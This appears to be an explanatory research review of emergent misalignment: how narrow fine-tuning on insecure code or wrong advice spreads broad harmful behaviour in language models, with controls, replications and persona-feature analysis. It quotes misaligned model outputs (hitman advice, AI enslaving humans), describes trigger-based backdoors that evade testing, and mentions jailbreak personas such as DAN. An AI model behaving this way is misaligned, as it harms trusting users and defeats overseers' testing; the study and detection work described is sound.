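# How training on one bad behaviour spreads to others: correlated features in post-training data

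## Co-occurring features and how fine-tuning can link them

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished language model to a particular use, often with only a few thousand examples. It can also change behaviour that those examples do not cover. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to recommend crimes and praise dictators in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task that does not contain it. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as ordinary helpful answers, can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. One possible explanation for this spread is correlated features, which are properties of text that tend to appear in the same training examples. If two properties always appear together, a model that learns one may well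 learn the other.

### From general text to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of general text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a novel or a forum thread well requires some understanding of the people in it, so a base model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, or personas. Post-training then makes the model behave like one particular speaker, the helpful assistant.

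Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on instruction data, which consists of prompts paired with answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, still by predicting the next token. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines this step and the two that commonly follow, preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be another model that has learned human preferences, or a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is right.

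*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models go through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion chosen more selectively, a stage for long documents, and then post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took only about nine. The midtraining mix already contained some instruction data, so general training and post-training are less separate than their names suggest.

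Fine-tuning can spread because all behaviours share one set of weights. In supervised fine-tuning each example adds a loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and θ stands for the model's weights. The optimiser nudges θ in whatever direction lowers L. The same weights also produce the answers to every other prompt, and no term in the formula protects those answers. An update that makes insecure code more likely will therefore change, at least slightly, what the model does when someone asks about dinner.

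Many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank of that product limits how many independent directions the correction can use. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses ranks of 1 and 32. Choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning can change the result. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B produced broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

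### Features as directions

At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B). A feature is a property of text that the model represents in this state, such as "insecure code", "formal tone" or "harmful request". Most research on how bad behaviour spreads assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states, and that the state moves further along that direction as the property becomes stronger. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of this assumption from a weak one. The strong version, that models represent all features this way, is false, since days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't guarantee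 that the same will work for other features or models.

A common way to find one is to subtract averages. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran true and false statements through a model and took

d = (mean state for true statements) − (mean state for false statements).

They then tested the direction by steering. Adding d to the model's state should make the model more likely to answer "true", and subtracting d should make it less likely. If the answers flip, the direction affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

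Researchers compare two directions a and b using cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so even a value of 0.2 is far above chance. A value near zero proves little because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in such spaces.

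### What the training data leave open

Suppose that a fine-tuning set contains a thousand requests for help with a program, and that every answer contains a security hole the user didn't ask for and isn't told about. Each answer then has two features, insecure code and unhelpfulness to the user. A model that learned "write insecure code" would fit these examples perfectly, and so would a model that learned "work against the user", as long as it did so by writing insecure code when asked for code. The training loss would be the same for both, and a simple regression would split the weight between the two features. The two models would differ only on prompts outside the set, such as requests for advice about a marriage or a medicine.

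Suppose the dataset also includes a few hundred examples in which a teacher asks for vulnerable code to show a class, and gets it. Those answers are insecure but helpful, so the data no longer fits the rule "work against the user", though it still fits "write insecure code".

The central dispute is over what a model learns when its training data fit more than one explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two kinds of answer. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who is writing and revises its picture of the author in all contexts at once. Marks and colleagues suggest asking of any training pair: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" On the accumulation account, training shifts the model along whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and bad behaviour spreads as a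 side effect because some of those directions also govern other behaviour, with no picture of the author involved.

The ambiguity can arise even when every training example is good. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 answers that rightly recommended keeping or sharing data, for example so that other scientists could reproduce a study. They then asked the models about cases where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as keeping the personal data of an app's users. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. Every training answer was correct in context, but the training set had no cases where keeping the data was wrong, so it fitted the rule "keep the data" as well as "keep research data".

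Adding good answers to privacy questions reduced the effect, while adding general safety examples did not reliably do so, even when there were four times as many of them as original training examples. This also suggests that the missing contrast mattered more than any general shortage of good behaviour. However, the test questions were deliberately worded like the training questions, and paraphrasing them weakened the effect without removing it.

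### Links that fine-tuning finds and links that it makes

Two features may have overlapping directions in a model before fine-tuning because they co-occur in general text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen in a small network trained to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia. When the compression was tight, the network gave related words overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This network was a toy model, not a language model, but full language models show a related pattern. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often the two terms of a factual relation occur together in pretraining text, the more likely the model is to represent the relation linearly.

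If training on general text has already placed two features close together, fine-tuning on one can move the other without creating a new connection. Otherwise, post-training may create the link, or even the feature itself. Du and colleagues found features with each origin in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction for truth was nearly the same in the base model and its post-trained versions, but the direction for refusal was different. Adding its own refusal direction made the post-trained model refuse every harmless prompt in the test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

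Nadaf extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, and found that blocking them during that fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. The structure therefore existed before the harmful training, but an "Instruct" model has already been through post-training, and Nadaf leaves open which stage produced the structure.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this more directly by varying the pretraining text about AI systems and keeping post-training the same. When prompted to behave well, a post-trained model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model whose pretraining text was left unfiltered. The effects of pretraining evidently persist through post-training, but their direction is harder to predict, because extra text about misaligned AI also left the post-trained model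 less misaligned than the unfiltered one.

### How researchers measure spread

The usual test comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions, many times each, that are unrelated to its training task. One question is what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another the user complains of boredom. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned, under the rule Nadaf states, if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

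The minimum coherence score keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned, but it does not test whether answers are true. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the judge's instructions allow a completely wrong answer to score 100 for coherence and reserve 50 for one that rambles. Studies also calculate misalignment rates differently. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) calculates its rates only from the answers left after dropping refusals, stray code and incoherent answers. Bakman and colleagues reverse the scale and count answers with a misalignment score of 70 or more as misaligned.

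These percentages depend heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. Nadaf notes that the original insecure-code experiments gave 20% misaligned answers on the eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judges and treatments of the threshold, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. A good judge can still agree closely with people. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge caught 85% of the answers that people labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest, which suggests that its errors led mostly to undercounting. Comparisons within one study, with the same judge and questions, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

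How broad the misalignment looks also depends on the test questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each combination and tested it on all the others. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. The effects of training on bad advice will therefore probably look broader if the test consists of requests for advice rather than summaries.

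### Why harmless training sets are needed

Harmless fine-tuning can also erode safety, so a rise in bad answers after fine-tuning on bad data does not show that the badness of the data caused it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on five ordinary datasets. With LoRA, the seven main models' rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points after training on each of two general instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and by 15 points after training on a set of coding instructions. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B, which had declined to explain how to rob a bank, began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA in this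 study, the reverse of the insecure-code result on Qwen2.5-32B.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent spread may be forgetting, with new training overwriting earlier safety training. Cao and colleagues ruled out one form of forgetting, in which models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states, froze it, and found that it still separated the two kinds of request in all 138 fine-tuned versions, even though the models refused less.

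Harmless data can also raise the standard misalignment score. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. When they instead used scatological but innocuous text, 4.52% did. A 5% rate after training on bad advice would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

Comparing the harmful training set with one that differs only in the feature under study helps isolate that feature's effect. Betley and colleagues compared their 6,000 insecure coding answers with secure answers to coding prompts, and the secure set did not produce similar misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues built two sets of human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both sets produced broad misalignment, but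 the downvoted answers produced more. Only the additional misalignment can be attributed to the bad answers, since fine-tuning on the upvoted forum answers produced the rest.

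## Insecure code and broad harmful behaviour

Betley and colleagues came across emergent misalignment while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code, and when they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Betley, Tan and colleagues call the discovery coincidental in *Emergent Misalignment*, the slides of a conference talk on the work. The researchers also ran a small survey to see whether other people could predict the result. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said that people did not expect it in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

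### The training set and the answers that followed

Each of the 6,000 training answers consists only of code and contains a security hole that the user didn't ask for and isn't told about. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The answer's code copies the file, then sets its permissions so that anyone on the machine can read, change or run it.

Betley and colleagues adapted the tasks from an earlier study of models with planted triggers. They removed every comment from the code, checked the variable names and searched the text for security terms. The words "kill" and "exploit" never appear, and "payload" appears five times, always inside an ordinary function call. A model therefore has to recognise the vulnerability from the code itself.

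After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, as the researchers had expected. The original model rarely did. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to users who hadn't asked for anything harmful. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On the eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

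So most of its answers were still ordinary. Evans described the result to 80,000 Hours as a mixture, in which the same question sometimes brings out the old helpful persona and sometimes a misaligned one. Separate training runs on the same data also produce models that misbehave at different rates.

The rate on the wider set of 48 questions was lower, about 6%, mainly because of how the researchers chose the two sets. They fixed the 48 in advance, to check that the effect was not limited to questions they had used while developing the experiment. They picked the eight afterwards because those questions brought out interesting behaviour.

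Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that the gap in alignment scores between models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code varied widely by question. The gap was 32 points when the user offered to grant the model a wish, 30 when the user asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and only about 2 when the user complained about their husband. It averaged 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48.

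In the replication, only 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to the eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 20% in the original, although the model family and the questions were the same. The 20% is best read as the result of one set of training runs on a favourable set of questions.

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee objected that 56 questions were too few, given how far the rate dropped on the pre-registered ones. The researchers replied that the exact size of the effect was not that important, since it varies with the model and the prompt, and that two existing benchmarks also showed the effect. On one of these, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Schreiber and Goldstein's replication found that the insecure-code model scored 63.5%, the secure-code model 83.0% and the original GPT-4o 75.5%.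 A difference of that size on questions that other people wrote for another purpose is good evidence that the effect is real, whatever its exact rate.

### What the controls rule out

As in the original experiment, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment in the replication, where only 0.2% of the secure-code model's answers counted as misaligned. So fine-tuning alone does not cause the misalignment, and neither does training on short answers that contain only code.

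A second control kept the same insecure code as answers but changed the request, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this set showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, which rules out the code alone as the cause. This also addresses a referee's worry that insecure code might contain sinister vocabulary, because any such vocabulary would be in both sets.

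*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the security-class set still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters more than the content of its answers. Giving a vulnerability to a teacher who asked for one doesn't suggest malice the way secretly adding one to a user's program does.

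Later tests complicate this conclusion. *Inoculation Prompting* found that the security-class models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when told, "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". *Conditional misalignment* placed the eight questions in text about preparing class materials, with an assurance that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. One GPT-4.1 model replied to a question about gender roles that women belong in the kitchen. Secure-code models stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

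The GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain by intent alone. If the model had taken the teacher's request at face value, the training set would have contained no evidence of a malicious writer, and the classroom wording would have had no harmful behaviour to trigger. A referee had suggested that the educational prompts act as strong contextual cues, and that the model need not perceive deception. The result gives this some support, since the model did tie its behaviour to the context. But the cue triggered harmful answers, which a purely reassuring cue would not do. Perhaps the model treated "for legitimate purposes only" as something people write when their purposes are not legitimate, though neither study tests this.

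To test whether the effect required code, Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were common. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question's format was similar to that of the training data. As controls, the researchers trained other models on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with no instruction or with an instruction to be helpful. These models showed zero or near-zero misalignment.

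The number sequences show that the effect is not limited to programming. They are weaker evidence that the model responded to the associations of 666. Evans told 80,000 Hours that in later experiments, one model passed a preference for owls to another through number sequences with no visible connection to owls, provided both models came from the same base model. GPT-4o both wrote the evil numbers and learned from them, so the sequences may have passed on the misalignment in a similar way, regardless of the numbers' associations.

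In another variant, the training answers contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger, such as a specific word. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally without it. The same weights produced both kinds of answer, so general damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the effect. A developer who did not know the trigger could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

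### Harmful answers without the loss of refusal

The remaining control tests whether training on insecure code causes broad misalignment simply by undoing safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreak fine-tuning. These models helped users who asked for something dangerous, but they did not show the same broad misalignment on innocent questions. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, while volunteering harmful advice to people who had not asked for any.

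Schreiber and Goldstein found that training GPT-4o on insecure code barely changed how often it refused harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests, their insecure-code version refused 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.0% for both the secure-code version and the original.

In the second round of review, one of the *Nature* referees still thought that refusal explained the finding. Earlier research had shown that a single direction inside a model controls whether it refuses, so the referee argued that it was unsurprising for training on a narrow dataset to make a model unlearn refusal everywhere. This was the referee's main concern, and the referee had substantial reservations about accepting the paper. The other referee recommended publication.

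The researchers answered in the *Peer Review File* that refusing protects against misuse by a malicious user, whereas emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour towards a user who has done nothing wrong. That distinction is sound, but the two kinds of behaviour could still depend on one internal mechanism. The experiments are more persuasive evidence that insecure code does not produce broad misalignment by weakening refusal, because the insecure-code models did not refuse much less, and the compliant models were less misaligned than the insecure-code models.

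Refusal is a poor candidate for the feature that spread from this dataset, because none of the 6,000 requests calls for a refusal. The insecure answers and the advice about the hitman both harm someone who trusted the assistant, and do so without warning. The replication offers some support for this explanation. Training on insecure code rather than secure code lowered GPT-4o's scores by 23 points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13 on a general test of alignment, but by only about 1 point on refusal. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the model may represent undisclosed insecure code as closer to deception than to misalignment in general. The tests use different scales, so the order of the first three means little, but the contrast with refusal is large.

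*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides another check by fine-tuning a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query. Before this fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, rather than general misalignment. Fine-tuning on datasets of incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Losing a habit of refusing harmful requests cannot have been the cause, because this model had no such habit to lose.

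Training a model to stop refusing requests may also make it somewhat misaligned. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of Anthropic's internal helpful-only models turned out to have a degree of misalignment that the company had not intended. Extensive training to help with anything may change a model more than a small jailbreak dataset does. The original comparison shows that a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly malicious, but not that this is always the case.

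### Why some models show the effect and others do not

Training on the same insecure code affects models very differently. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, compared with a fifth for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 gave very few and GPT-4o-mini almost none. A referee pointed out that in the original submission, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions about 3% of the time or less. The researchers responded by citing the higher rates from GPT-4.1 and other groups' results on datasets of bad advice.

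Large open models can be affected too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B as well as in the two GPT models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters on insecure code, in two runs. But only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

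Across these models and GPT-4o, the strength of the effect correlated with model size (r = 0.67). This suggests that larger models show a stronger effect, but the sample is small and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein also concede that the correlation may be due to the two models with the largest effects, or to differences between model families.

Evans has a plausible explanation for why size would matter. To recognise the harm in one of these answers, a model has to detect the vulnerability and infer that the user did not ask for it and may run the code unaware. A weaker model may represent the answer simply as code. The data would still contain both insecure code and harm to the user, but the model could learn only from the insecure code. Smaller models do become misaligned when the harm is easier to detect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless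 medical advice, and the alignment scores of all 12 fell.

That last result also bears on a dispute over the name "emergent misalignment". A referee called it hype and a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems, and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. Betley and colleagues first replied that too many papers already used the name. They later added that language model researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they argue in their supplement that this is true of the effect. The argument is fairly convincing for insecure code, but much less so for bad advice, which other researchers have used to misalign models with as few as half a billion parameters.

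### Learning the task before the misalignment

A model can learn to write insecure code before it starts behaving badly in general, which suggests that the two are separable. Betley and colleagues tracked both behaviours while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller open model. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in the code they wrote before about step 40, but in their answers to the alignment questions only after it. However, skill at the coding task kept improving as misalignment rose, and they concluded that stopping training early was unlikely to solve the problem.

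Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more hopeful conclusion from larger models. They saved copies of each model throughout training and identified the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than the matching model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had already acquired at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill. OpenAI does not release intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task and lost about three-quarters of the excess misalignment.

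These results show that a model can learn to write insecure code with little of the broader change in behaviour, so the task itself does not make that change inevitable. They are less reassuring about safety, because a copy passed if the test found no significant difference, which can also happen when a difference is small. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

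The effect seems to require changes to the model's weights, since Betley and colleagues could not reproduce it by putting examples of insecure code in the prompt. Training on more data strengthened the effect, but repeated passes over the same data did not.

### Models without post-training

GPT-4o had already learned to be a helpful assistant before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. That earlier post-training might have created the link between insecure code and broad harmful behaviour, for instance by teaching the model to group many kinds of bad behaviour as things an assistant should avoid. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the secure and insecure code sets.

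The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so the researchers rewrote the questions as parts of a small web application for the model to complete. They also raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95, because many answers were harmless apart from an insecure command. They checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the secure-code models did not. The rate was higher than for the post-trained version of the same model on the same questions.

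A referee objected that asking a model to complete a web application is too close to the training data to count as a test of broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues replied with examples, including one in which the application needed a response to a bored user and the model suggested that the user hurt themselves, which is not a security flaw. The objection still limits what the measured rates show, because an answer can be both insecure code and misaligned. They give the example of a script that pops up the words "join my cult", and they advise caution about the absolute rates.

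In a further experiment with base models, Betley and colleagues varied only the labels on the two speakers. After insecure-code training, 58.2% of answers were misaligned when the training format used the labels "User" and "Assistant", compared with 5.6% when it used "User_1" and "User_2". The secure-code models stayed below 3% with either format. The code was the same, so the tenfold difference must come from who the model took the writer to be. One possible reason is that "Assistant" names a single character who appears in every conversation, while "User_2" could be a different person each time, so one User_2's bad code is weak evidence about the next.

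Evidence from other base models is mixed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base each became misaligned in one of two training runs. The post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both runs and the post-trained Qwen3-30B in neither, so post-training did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect.

The link between insecure code and broader harm therefore does not require post-training. But the link may not come from ordinary human writing alone, because the pretraining data for a recent base model such as Qwen2.5-Coder very probably includes many conversations with AI assistants and much speculation about what such assistants would do if they turned against people.

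## Bad advice and persona features in GPT-4o

Bad advice in plain English is easier to recognise as harmful than a vulnerability in code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to everyday questions and found that this also caused broad misalignment. They then searched the model's internal states for the features responsible.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

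GPT-4o wrote the training data itself. It produced 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, car maintenance, personal finance, careers, education, mathematics and science. For every question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user reports frequent nosebleeds after using the sauna. The correct answer recommends a saline spray and seeing a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body gets used to the heat. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin to thin the blood, which sounds informed but would make the bleeding worse.

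The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a copy trained only on wrong car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

The team scored the models on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues but used a stricter definition of misalignment, under which a wish for more power counted only if it was malicious. They also resampled any answer that was incoherent, off-topic, absurd or a refusal. Models trained on obviously wrong answers about health, cars, mathematics or science had misalignment scores between 56% and 62%, and those trained on subtly wrong answers scored between 60% and 71%. The insecure-code model scored about 20%.

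There are reasons to be cautious about both gaps. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the scoring excluded, and this may partly explain the small lead of the subtle sets. The code answers were generated by a different process, and the model trained on them often replied in code, which did not count as misaligned. But subtle errors clearly spread at least as well as obvious ones, and a person checking a dataset is more likely to miss the subtle ones.

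To test how much bad data was enough to cause misalignment, the team mixed correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 examples each. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas for code it took three quarters.

Misalignment from wrong advice also generally increased with model size, except among the smallest models. The team took models from the GPT-4o family pretrained with different amounts of computation, taught them the chat format with light supervised fine-tuning, and then trained them on right or wrong advice about health or cars. The smallest models gave incoherent and apparently misaligned answers whether the advice was right or wrong. All the models had very little post-training, so the link between bad advice and broader harm does not depend on the long post-training that a commercial chat model receives.

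### Rewarding wrong answers

With supervised fine-tuning, bad behaviour might spread simply because the model copies other traits of the writer. GPT-4o wrote thousands of wrong answers when prompted to, and those answers might carry such traits, as the evil number sequences may have done. Reinforcement learning gives a model much less to copy, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.

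The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on insecure code and on health, legal and car questions. Another model graded the answers and gave higher rewards to inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. Misalignment rose during training, except in one run on health advice, which collapsed before the model had learned the task. Models rewarded for accurate answers never became misaligned.

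The grader gives each answer a single number, which cannot describe a malicious character in any detail. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is a good argument against explaining the misalignment as simple copying, since any behaviour the grader did not reward had to come from the model itself.

In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often considered how ChatGPT should reply. When a version trained with rewards for insecure code was asked for its views on gender roles, it reasoned that it should answer as a "bad boy persona" and gave a sexist answer. Other reasoning mentioned "AntiGPT", or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a character that users ask chatbots to play to get around their rules. However, fewer than one in ten of the reasoning texts mentioned any persona other than ChatGPT. Models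 rewarded for correct advice sometimes mentioned one too, though less often.

### Models without safety training

The link between bad advice and other bad behaviour also does not come from safety training. GPT-4o's developers removed safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data of a helpful-only version, so it never learned which requests to refuse. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it still became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

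Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The ordinary and helpful-only versions of o3-mini both started with a misalignment score of 0%, but the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model's starting tendencies matter more when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates someone else's. If so, safety training would slow the spread by making harmful answers rarer, leaving fewer to reward.

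The helpful-only GPT-4o also shows why it is important to read the answers behind a misalignment score. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the model's score to as much as three times the original 7%, but most of the bad answers were still of the same few kinds as before, such as suggestions of suicide. Fine-tuning on wrong advice produced a much wider range of bad answers.

### How model diffing works

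Comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing. The OpenAI team did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions:

a ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Here *a* is the model's state at one token, *dᵢ* is a fixed direction, called a latent, and *zᵢ* is how active that latent is. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 could be active on any one token.

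The team trained it on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model while that model processed pretraining text. They chose this text because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied the autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using the 44 test prompts, and calculated for each latent

Δᵢ = (mean zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (mean zᵢ before).

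They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, one for each subject and one for insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.

A latent can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the researchers tested the candidates by steering. They added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's state at every token and measured how many answers became misaligned. For the 40 most effective latents, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They also subtracted the directions from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour went away. This left ten latents with strong effects.

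The team waited until this point to examine what the latents represented. They looked at the web text and chat conversations that activated each latent most, and had another model suggest descriptions. They also looked at which words each latent's direction made more likely.

This procedure needs a test that already brings out the bad behaviour. But when the team ranked latents using only the fine-tuning examples, the four most important still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor could therefore find suspicious features without knowing what to test for, but would still need a known behaviour to show that the features cause it.

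Ranking by change in activity can also miss important features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead compared pairs of good and bad answers that one misaligned model gave to the same prompt. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. The top 100 latents by this estimate included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity.

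The strongest latent, the "provocative" feature, responded to angry political argument. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. The same latent ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and adding it to that model raised such endorsements by 40 points. Two faults that look quite different to a person can therefore share a feature inside the model.

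### The toxic persona latent

In the original study, the latent with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as German airmen in the Second World War joking about firing on crowds. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), especially those that ask the model to play a character without limits. It separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

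Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, almost as high as the score after training on bad advice. The steered model's answers read like a comic-book villain's. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models removed almost all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but less of that caused by bad legal advice. OpenAI calls the method a "blunt instrument" and notes that steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

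Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm. One was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, and another on descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Models trained on obviously wrong answers activated some of the sarcasm latents more, which fits their greater tendency to give absurd replies. Models trained on subtly wrong answers instead activated a latent for understatement.

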